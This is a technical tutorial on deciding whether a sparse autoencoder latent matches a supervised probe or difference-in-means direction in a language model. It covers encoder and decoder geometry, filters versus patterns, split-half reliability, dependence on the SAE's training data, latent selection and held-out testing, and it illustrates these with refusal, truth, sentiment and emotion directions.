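# How to decide whether a sparse autoencoder latent matches a known probe or contrast direction

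## What is being compared, and what a match could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of another model, usually a language model, using a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers train it without labels and afterwards find that many of its units track recognisable things, such as a landmark, an error in computer code, or flattery. Older methods start from a concept. A researcher collects statements labelled true and false, or reviews labelled positive and negative, and looks for a direction in the model's activity that separates them. Papers sometimes report that an SAE has "rediscovered" a truth direction or a sentiment direction. Such reports need careful judgment because an SAE unit and a direction found with labels are different kinds of object, and saying that they "match" can mean at least four things.

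### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector $h$ that typically contains thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers often assume that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, so that $h$ lies further along a positive-sentiment direction when the text is more positive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many supporting cases but also exceptions, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle.

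Papers often call the units of an SAE "features", but the same word also names the concepts themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) keeps the two apart: a feature is a concept that the model operates on, and a latent is a learned direction that may encode one. Latent number $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, a bias $c_i$, a threshold $\theta_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder decides whether the latent fires, and how strongly:

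$$z_i = e_i \cdot h + c_i, \qquad f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The decoder then adds up the decoder directions of the latents that fired, each in proportion to its activation $f_i$, together with a fixed bias $b$:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Designs differ in the threshold. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets it to zero for every latent, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate positive threshold for each, learned during training. Both designs are trained to minimise the squared length of $h - \hat h$ plus a penalty, which depends on the size of the latents' activations in the older design and on the number of active latents in the newer one. No term in the loss refers to a concept, so if a latent comes to track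 sentiment, it does so because this helps to reconstruct $h$ with a small penalty.

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from the original activation $h$ by the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

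### Directions found with labels

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The usual version, logistic regression, turns the score $w \cdot h$ (plus an optional constant) into a probability that the concept is present, and the weight vector $w$ then serves as the direction for the concept. The difference-in-means direction needs no training at all. It is the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean on examples without it:

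$$\delta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The two recipes can give almost the same vector. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied both to adjectives in template film reviews and found a cosine similarity of 0.991 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from -1 to 1.)

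But they can differ, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, along another that is not at right angles to it. Topic varies independently of truth, so it averages out of $\delta$, leaving the truth direction. Logistic regression instead tilts $w$ away from the topic direction, because variation in topic would otherwise affect the scores. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. So $\delta$ estimates how activations move when the concept changes, while $w$ is better for scoring an activation for the concept. Either can be the reference direction, meaning the supervised direction that a latent is compared with.

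### One vector against two and a threshold

A supervised direction is a single vector, however it was produced, and researchers commonly use it both to detect the concept and to change the model's behaviour. A latent has separate parts for these two uses. The encoder direction $e_i$ and the threshold determine when the latent fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it contributes when it fires. The training loss does not force $e_i$ and $d_i$ to be the same.

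*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) expresses this difference mathematically. If we rewrite all activations in new coordinates, $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, then a displacement $v$, such as the difference between two mean activations, becomes $Av$. A readout $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep the score $w \cdot h$ unchanged. Difference-in-means directions are displacements and probes are readouts, so they transform differently even though both are stored as lists of numbers. In an SAE, encoder directions transform as readouts and decoder directions transform as displacements.

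This suggests that a probe is best compared with the encoder direction, and a difference-in-means vector with the decoder direction. The opposite pairings are possible, but their cosine similarity generally depends on the choice of coordinates. For a probe $w$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, the inner product $w \cdot d_i$ keeps its value under any such change of coordinates, while the cosine similarity generally does so only if $A$ rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space.

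The detecting side can also improve by itself. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an SAE design whose encoder scores activations by cosine similarity instead of inner product. On eight classification tasks, the score of the best single latent rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, with reconstruction quality tied. A claim that "the latent matches the probe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of the latent matches.

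### How a probe's score divides among latents

By the definition of the reconstruction error, $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$. Taking the inner product of both sides with a probe $w$ gives

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot b \;+\; w \cdot \varepsilon .$$

The probe's score is the sum of contributions from the latents that fired, a constant, and whatever the probe picks up from the part of the activation that the SAE missed ($w \cdot \varepsilon$). *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to a truth probe but leaves out the last two terms, so the result is approximate. Its accuracy depends on the SAE. The paper's SAE, on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, reconstructed activations with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals. That is close, but the SAE was not trained to keep $w \cdot \varepsilon$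 small for this particular probe.

A latent's contribution to the probe score is its activation times the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe, if both vectors have length 1. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.3, while one with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 and an activation of 8 contributes 0.8. The best-aligned latent may therefore contribute little to the score on a given input. It may even be inactive, for instance because of absorption, where a more specific latent represents the general concept in its place.

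The same algebra works for the difference-in-means direction. Averaging the equation for $h$ over each class and subtracting makes the bias cancel:

$$\delta = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-}\right) d_i + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\right).$$

A latent has a share in $\delta$ only if its average activation differs between the two classes.

### Removing and adding

Three interventions test what a latent or a direction does inside the model. Latent ablation subtracts a latent's contribution, replacing $h$ with $h - f_i d_i$, so it changes nothing when the latent is inactive. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along a unit vector $u$, replacing $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ on every input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $h + \alpha v$, while the model runs. The two ablations can have different effects even when $d_i$ and $u$ are the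 same vector. Templeton and colleagues leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place when they edit a latent, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) does the same. Otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the reconstruction error.

### Four meanings of "match"

Someone who reports that a latent matches a reference direction may mean any of these:

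1. Same direction. The vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is close to 1.
2. Same responses. Over a wide range of text, the latent's activation rises and falls with the activation's projection on the reference direction.
3. Same sorting. As classifiers, the two separate labelled examples equally well.
4. Same use. The model uses the two interchangeably, so that removing or adding either one changes its output in the same way.

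*EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing needless refusals of emotional prompts, is an example of the narrowest usage. It selects latents solely by the absolute cosine similarity between their decoder directions and a refusal direction, so a latent that points the opposite way also qualifies.

An invented model shows how much the four can differ. Its activation is $(x, y, z)$, where $x$ measures how warm the wording is, $y$ how many exclamation marks there are, and $z$ how recently the word "great" appeared. In ordinary text, each number varies evenly between 0 and 10, independently of the others. Later layers score "great" as the next word by computing $x + z$, and do not use $y$. A researcher has already found the reference direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and tests it on some mildly worded reviews. The positive reviews have the activation $(1, 1, 0)$ and the negative ones $(0, 0, 0)$, so the reference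 direction sorts them perfectly. We can compare this direction with four latents, all with an encoder bias of zero.

| Latent | Encoder | Threshold | Decoder | Same direction (decoder) | Same responses | Same sorting | Same use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 9 | (1, 0, 0) | yes | no | no | only when added |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (0, 1, 0) | no | yes | no | no |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | no | no | yes | no |
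| D | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | no | no | no | yes, on average |

Latent A points exactly along the reference direction but does not activate on nine inputs in ten, including every labelled review. Directional ablation of the reference direction lowers the score for "great" by 5 on average, while ablating A lowers it by only 0.95. Latent B has a correlation of about 0.996 with the reference direction over ordinary text, but it is useless for classifying these reviews because the mildly positive ones fall below its threshold. Nearly identical responses do not guarantee identical sorting. Latent C sorts the reviews perfectly, but by using their exclamation marks. Latent D has nothing to do with warmth, but adding it raises the score exactly as much as adding the reference direction, and removing either has the same average effect. B is an exaggeration, since a latent that writes along $y$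 whenever $x$ is high would worsen the reconstruction, and training would tend to correct it.

In real models, too, two directions can classify statements about equally well but differ in how much they affect the model's behavior. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic probe and a difference-in-means probe on the same statements about cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two were about equally accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. But when they added each direction to make the model treat false statements as true, the logistic direction achieved 0.13 of the full effect and the difference-in-means direction achieved 0.77. The difference was much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B, where the figures were 0.55 and 0.58.

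Alignment is also a weak guide to which latents the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the sixteen latents best aligned with their truth probe, the model's True/False answer flipped on 6.1% of statements. Ablating sixteen latents chosen by both alignment and activation flipped it on 17.6%. For responses, Guo and colleagues proved that data on how activations vary with a model's output do not in general determine what an intervention will do. In one example, picked after their main analysis, the model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on such data barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

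Park and colleagues, in work that Lee and colleagues survey, split the linear representation hypothesis into claims about a shared subspace, measurement with a probe and intervention with a steering vector. They showed that a suitable choice of inner product unifies these claims, but their proof covers only a model's last layer. Researchers often train SAEs on much earlier layers, where the proof does not close the gaps described above.

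### What hangs on the claim

People disagree about what a match shows. Some conclude that SAEs find real structure. SAEs are trained without labels, so if a latent agrees with a labelled direction, the concept is probably something the model represents and not just a product of the labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) runs a controlled test of this idea with an image model. It trains the SAEs on activations from one image collection and uses the labelled object classes of another only for evaluation.

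The other conclusion is that SAEs add little. If a latent reproduces what a labelled dataset already gives, a dictionary of millions of latents looks like an inefficient way to get it. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs do not consistently improve on probing methods that don't use them. Sometimes there is no latent to compare. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but no single latent passed the validation tests for that task.

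Templeton and colleagues took seven latents that steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully and built a difference-in-means vector for each, using one or two examples on each side of the contrast. Two of the vectors steered about as well as the latent. In the other five cases, only the latent was useful. The researchers say supervised vectors might do as well or better with more examples, and they expect SAEs to be most valuable for uncovering concepts that nobody had thought to label.

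How much a match supports either conclusion depends on the kind of match. Equal sorting is enough to show someone who only wants a classifier that the latent adds little to the probe. It is not enough to show real structure, because latent C, which responds only to exclamation marks, would pass the same test.

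## Choose the reference direction and the candidate latent

Four choices made before the comparison can each raise or lower the final agreement: how to compute the reference direction, what data to compute it from, which SAE to search, and which of its latents to pick as the candidate.

### Why a probe and a difference in means can diverge

By Marks and Tegmark's result, the best linear classifier for two classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. A two-dimensional example shows how far this can be from $\delta$ itself. Suppose

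$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2.7 \\ 2.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, which is noisy. The second coordinate is the same on average in both classes, but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Inverting the matrix gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1.71}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2.7 \\ -2.7 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

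The cosine similarity between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{1 + 2.7^2} \approx 0.35$, an angle of about 70 degrees. The classifier gives its largest weight to the second coordinate, in which the classes do not differ, because that coordinate predicts the noise in the first. Subtracting 2.7 times the second coordinate from the first shrinks the spread within each class from 3 to about 1.3 and leaves the gap between the classes at 1. For normally distributed activations, this raises the accuracy from 57% to 65%. If the gap were 6 instead of 1, the accuracies would be 84% and 99%, and the cosine similarity would still be 0.35. Two directions for the same concept, computed from the same data, can therefore both be good classifiers despite a large angle between them.

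The probe also depends on the penalty that researchers usually place on large weights. This penalty has roughly the effect of replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is its strength. In the example, the cosine similarity between the probe and the mean difference rises from 0.35 without a penalty to 0.60 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.97 at $\lambda = 10$. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies the difference in means, the covariance-corrected version and logistic regression side by side. It sets $\lambda$ to one millionth for the corrected version, so the correction acts at nearly full strength. A report that a latent matches "the probe" should therefore state the penalty.

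### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they tried to read the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues proposed a distinction in 2014 that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply to neural networks. A filter is a readout, such as a linear probe, and a pattern is a displacement, such as the difference in means. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into the corresponding pattern:

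$$a = \Sigma w .$$

In the example, $\Sigma\,(1, -2.7)^\top = (1.71, 0)^\top$, which points along $\delta$ again.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap in real models. They took internal states from runs in which a model reasoned in writing, copied each into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict this outcome from the state alone. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its own pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99 in both models. The similarity of 0.991 that Tigges and colleagues found between a sentiment probe and a difference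 in means therefore does not predict the similarity for another concept or layer.

Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder acts as a filter and its decoder as a pattern, and that the two coincide only if the dictionary is orthogonal, which is impossible when it has more latents than the activation has dimensions. This again pairs the probe with the encoder and the difference in means with the decoder, as the changes of coordinates did. Correlated noise gives a more practical reason for this pairing. In the example, a decoder pointing exactly along $\delta$ would have a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with a good probe. Someone who has only a published probe can still compare it with the decoder by first multiplying the probe by the covariance of the activations.

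Comparing the probe with the encoder has its own weakness. Both are filters, and a filter depends on the noise it has to cancel. The probe's noise covariance comes from the labelled examples, which may all be one-sentence film reviews, while the encoder is trained on whatever text was used for the SAE. Two good filters for the same concept can differ for this reason alone. The decoder and the difference in means are patterns, which don't depend on the noise in this way, so a low cosine similarity between them is usually more informative than a low one between encoder and probe.

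The choice also matters for interventions. Directional ablation of the filter in the example would leave the class means 94% as far apart as before, so another classifier could still find the concept. Directional ablation of the pattern makes the means equal. Fel and colleagues prove that, among interventions that remove a single direction, only those that subtract along the pattern leave no linearly readable trace of the concept. They also tested directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the type of bird. They trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on a chosen "background" direction, and measured accuracy on the group of images that each classifier handled worst. This accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one when the penalty used the pure filter, and above 95% and 94% when it used the difference in means.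 The classifiers apparently relied on the background along a direction close to the pattern, and penalizing the filter did not prevent this.

However, the argument that the difference in means recovers the concept's own direction holds only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the labelled data. In the invented model above, the positive reviews were warmer than the negative ones but also had more exclamation marks, so their mean difference is $(1, 1, 0)$. Its cosine similarity with the warmth direction $(1, 0, 0)$ is 0.71. A latent that responded only to warmth would look like a mediocre match because the reviews also differed in exclamation marks.

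Even well-built contrasts for the same concept may give different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for different categories of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differ geometrically, but steering along any of them makes the model refuse more, with similar results. A latent could therefore match the refusal direction from one dataset but not the one from another, so anyone claiming a match has to name the dataset.

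### How reliable is the reference?

A reference direction is an estimate from a limited number of examples, and noise in it lowers every cosine similarity computed with it. To measure the noise, we can split the labelled data into two halves, compute the direction on each, and take the cosine similarity $r$ between the two results. Write the two estimates as

$$\delta_A = \delta^* + n_A, \qquad \delta_B = \delta^* + n_B,$$

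where $\delta^*$ is the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are independent noise of about the same length $\lVert n \rVert$. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the two noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to $\delta^*$. Then

$$r \approx \frac{\lVert\delta^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta^*\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}, \qquad \cos(\delta_A, \delta^*) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta^*\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta^*\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}} \approx \sqrt{r}.$$

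If the halves have a cosine similarity of 0.65, each has an expected cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$ with the true direction $\delta^*$. Even a latent whose decoder pointed exactly along $\delta^*$ would then be expected to score only 0.81 against either half. Using all the data raises this ceiling because it halves the variance of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, estimates the agreement for the full sample from the agreement $r$ between halves. For $r = 0.65$ it gives 0.79, so the ceiling rises to $\sqrt{0.79} \approx 0.89$, and a latent that scores 0.85 might be close to a perfect match. If the halves agreed at 0.98, the ceiling would be above 0.99, and 0.85 would fall clearly short of it.

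The reliability of a reference direction can vary widely between languages. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, with 100 pairs on 25 topics in each language. They used ten topics to choose a layer in each of four models, then split the other fifteen into halves in 100 random ways. With activations from the last token, agreement between the directions from the two halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

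This was hard to detect from classifier accuracy. Logistic probes at the same layers predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, the Yoruba probe was right 62.5% of the time, even though the agreement between halves was only 0.10. By the formulas above, a direction computed from all fifteen topics would have a ceiling of about 0.43. That estimate is optimistic because the 95% interval for the agreement included zero. A reference this unreliable can't be used to judge whether a latent matches it.

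Said and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reference on identical splits. The difference in means was more reproducible than the probe's weights in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and way of reading out activations. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, the figures were 0.86 for the difference in means and 0.52 for the weights. Said and colleagues chose layers by how stable the difference in means was, which may have favoured it. Mehrafarin and Konstas did not choose layers this way, and they also found the difference in means more reproducible. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for LLaMA's probe weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, against 0.99 for the difference in means. The figures for the weights are inflated because any two training sets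 shared three quarters of their questions. A probe may need considerably more labelled data than a difference in means before it can serve as a reference.

The reference direction is reliable for some concepts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.9 between refusal directions computed on resampled data, except in early-to-middle layers of some Qwen3-8B models, where they fall to 0.7–0.8. These similarities come from bootstrap samples, which are drawn repeatedly from the same examples. Because the samples overlap, their directions tend to agree more than directions computed from separate halves of the data, and the square-root rule doesn't apply.

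Agreement between halves doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. In the invented reviews, the mean difference would agree perfectly across halves even though it includes the effect of the exclamation marks. Said and colleagues found this problem in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they averaged Yoruba activations over all tokens, the layer with the highest agreement reached 0.943, but its "sentiment" direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. They therefore excluded any layer where this similarity was 0.15 or more. They also kept all pairs on the same topic in one half, so that shared topics wouldn't inflate the agreement.

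A reference direction can be reliable without being specific to its concept. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and computed directions for four emotions by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on emotional ones. To test their specificity, Kuli built each direction from five of the ten speakers and compared it with directions built from the other five. At layer 24, the agreement between the two "angry" directions was 0.65, and the agreement between "angry" and "surprise" was 0.60. For "happy", the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with agreement between its two directions 0.58 higher than its agreement with the closest other emotion.

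A cosine similarity of 0.6 with Moshi's "angry" direction would not be enough to call a latent an anger latent, because the direction for surprise is just as similar to "angry". Noise also makes the emotions look more distinct than they are. If two estimates of the "angry" direction have a similarity of only 0.65, the underlying directions for anger and surprise must be closer than 0.60. A probe at the same layer told anger from surprise with 87.5% accuracy, so the information that separates them is present. But the "angry" direction is computed as a difference from neutral speech, which mostly captures what the emotions have in common. Adding it made the model's speech sound happy more than angry to an automatic emotion classifier. A reference computed from angry minus surprised recordings would be a better test of an anger latent. At the least, a report should give the latent's cosine similarity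 with the nearest rival concepts as well as with the intended one.

The emotions also looked more alike when every direction included all ten speakers, and Kuli attributes roughly a third of that similarity to shared voices. Similarly, if two reference directions for text come from the same prompts or templates, part of their cosine similarity reflects the prompts.

### Which SAE to search

An SAE may have no latent for a concept because the concept was rare in its training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, with identical settings, including 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection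 of mostly non-conversational text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

Before looking at single latents, they checked whether each SAE as a whole preserved the refusal direction. They ran the harmful and harmless activations through the SAE and took the mean difference of the reconstructions. This reconstructed direction is the sum over latents in the earlier equation for $\delta$, without the difference in reconstruction error. The chat SAE's version had a much higher cosine similarity with the original direction than the Pile SAE's. A gap between the reconstructed and original directions limits the later analysis of single latents. If their cosine similarity were 0.8, for example, the reconstructed direction could account for at most 64% of the original's squared length.

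The chat SAE also needed far fewer latents to fit the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues fitted it with a growing number of decoder directions, adding the latents with the largest activation differences first. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than the chat SAE did with one. Standard measures of quality showed a much smaller gap. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE 75%. The researchers suggest that instructions to do harm are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, so an SAE trained on it gains too little from using a latent on them.

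The SAE's training data mattered more than which version of the model it was trained on. The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. These results come from one small model and one SAE per dataset. EleutherAI found that the random seed also matters, since many latents in one SAE have no close counterpart in another trained with a different seed.

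If no latent matches a reference, we should therefore first check the cosine similarity between the reconstructed direction and the original. If it is low, the SAE has failed to capture the direction, and the search gives little evidence about whether the model represents the concept as a single unit. If it is high, the direction is probably divided among several latents. The check needs only the labelled examples and one pass through the SAE.

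### Picking the candidate latent

Researchers choose the latent to compare in several ways, and the method influences what they find. Three are common:

- **Encoder cosine.** Take the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. For a difference in means, use the decoder direction instead.
- **One-latent sparse probing.** Train a classifier on the activation of one latent at a time, and take the latent that sorts the labelled examples best.
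- **Mean activation difference.** Take the latent with the largest $\lvert \bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-} \rvert$, after rescaling all decoder directions to length 1 so that the activations are comparable.

Encoder cosine doesn't depend on the threshold or the data, so the latent with the highest cosine can be one that never fires on the labelled examples. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, the highest cosine will also be well above zero by chance. In the invented model, latents A and B share an encoder direction, so encoder cosine can't distinguish them. The other two methods both select latent C, which responds to exclamation marks, because it is the only one of the four that fires on any review.

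Sparse probing and mean activation difference can also rank latents differently. Suppose one latent has an activation of exactly 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. It classifies every example correctly and has a mean difference of 1. A second latent fires on everything, with an average activation of 32 on positive examples and 30 on negative ones, and a standard deviation of 8. It would classify only about 55% of examples correctly, but it ranks first by mean difference because its difference is 2. That ranking correctly reflects the second latent's contribution to $\delta$, which is twice as large even though the latent is a poor detector.

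Ranking latents by mean activation difference and by cosine similarity with the refusal direction picked the same latent in one of Kissane and colleagues' two SAEs and different latents in the other. In the chat SAE, latent 25840 ranked highest on both measures, and it fired mostly at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, latent 9542 had the largest mean difference, but it often fired at the end of the assistant's replies and had no obvious link to refusal. Latent 25271 had the highest cosine similarity and responded to mentions of harm such as "bomb". When the two methods pick different latents, a paper that reports only one of them can make the match look much clearer than it is.

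The method should fit the claim. One-latent probing suits the claim that a latent detects the concept, and mean activation difference suits the claim that the latent accounts for the difference between the two classes. It also helps to run the other methods and report whether they find the same latent.

### Why not to encode the direction itself

Feeding a reference direction into the SAE to see which latents fire can give an almost meaningless answer, even though the direction has the same number of coordinates as an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, computed from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they also fed in a vector of zeros.

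| Latent | Activation on corrigibility vector | Activation on zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four latents were in the top five for both the corrigibility vector and the vector of zeros, with almost the same activations. A vector of zeros represents nothing, so the latents fired because of the encoder's biases. The corrigibility vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so its inner products with the encoder directions were too small to change the latents' activations much.

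Rescaling the difference between two mean activations does not solve the problem, because it cannot restore the components that activations have whatever the text, which the subtraction removed. For example, random prompts have strongly negative values along the direction of latent 4888, and the encoder has a large positive bias that cancels them. The subtraction removes the negative values but not the bias, so the latent fires.

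Another problem is that SAE activations cannot be negative. Among the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more on the negative prompts. A faithful decomposition of the contrast direction would give these latents negative coefficients, but the SAE can only give them zero.

The missing negative values can also produce positive activations on other latents. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the corrigibility vector points away from it, and the SAE gave it an activation of zero. Latent 14004 has a cosine similarity of -0.82 with latent 3517, so a component of $-1$ along latent 14004 contributes $+0.82$ along latent 3517. Latent 3517 fired on the corrigibility vector, although it hardly ever fired on the prompts used to compute that vector. Someone who looked for "the corrigibility latent" by running the vector through the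 SAE might have chosen latent 3517.

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two sides of the contrast separately. For each pair of prompts, we run the positive and negative activations through the SAE, subtract the negative side's latent activations from the positive side's, and average the differences over all pairs. This gives each latent the coefficient $\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-}$, the same quantity that the mean-activation-difference method ranks. The SAE receives only normal activations, and the coefficients can be negative. When Kissane and colleagues computed them for the chat SAE, the third-largest was $-0.79$, for a latent that fires at the end of harmless instructions. Encoding the refusal direction itself could not have given that latent a negative value. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that each difference now contains the reconstruction errors of two activations.

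### Keep fresh data for the tests

Whichever method finds the candidate, the candidate should be tested on examples that weren't used to find it. Suppose an SAE had 32,768 latents, each no better than a coin toss at sorting 100 labelled examples. If the latents' results were independent, the best latent would still get about 70 of the 100 right, but it would get only about 50 right on 100 new examples. Real latents are neither independent nor all useless, so the score will usually be less inflated than this, but it is hard to know by how much without new data.

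The same error can affect cosine similarities. The difference in means contains each latent's decoder direction, weighted by the difference in the latent's mean activation between positive and negative examples. If a latent happens to fire more often on the positive examples in a small sample, it ranks near the top and the reference direction tilts towards its decoder direction. Choosing the latent and computing the reference direction from the same examples therefore inflates the cosine similarity between them.

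It is safest to compute the reference direction on one part of the labelled data, choose the layer and the latent on a second, and make the reported comparisons on a third. Examples that share a topic, speaker or template should stay in the same part, for the same reason as in the split-half test. It also helps to repeat the analysis with different divisions. When Said and colleagues divided their topics in twenty ways, the agreement of the Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B ranged from $-0.12$ to $0.28$, while that of the English direction stayed between $0.83$ and $0.89$.

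## Measure the angle between them

We can compute the cosine similarity between a reference direction and a candidate latent in one line of code. Its meaning depends on whether we used the latent's encoder or decoder vector, how many latents we searched, how unevenly the activations vary across directions, and which inner product defines the angle.

### Two cosines, with their signs

A reference direction $u$ has two cosine similarities with a latent: $\cos(u, e_i)$ with its encoder direction and $\cos(u, d_i)$ with its decoder direction.

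The reference direction must come from the same point in the model as the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often reuse a direction from one layer in another because both layers' activations have the same number of dimensions, although the coordinates may not mean the same thing in both.

The main figure is the encoder cosine for a probe and the decoder cosine for a difference in means. The other cosine is also worth reporting, because a latent's encoder and decoder can point in quite different directions. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured the inner product $e_i \cdot d_i$ for every latent in published SAEs on three language models. The values clustered near 1 and near 0, and Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the latents near 0 are artifacts of training. In one SAE, the inner product correlated at 0.65 with how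 closely a second, larger SAE reproduced the latent, but at only 0.32 with a score for how interpretable the latent was.

A latent's encoder and decoder can have an inner product of 1 and still point in different directions. If the decoder has length 1 and the encoder length 2, an inner product of 1 means a cosine of 0.5. *HiPACE* (2026) reports the cosine for 50 latents in an SAE on the small model Pythia-160m, with an average of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.59. These latents responded most often to families of related words, so they probably came from the better-behaved cluster.

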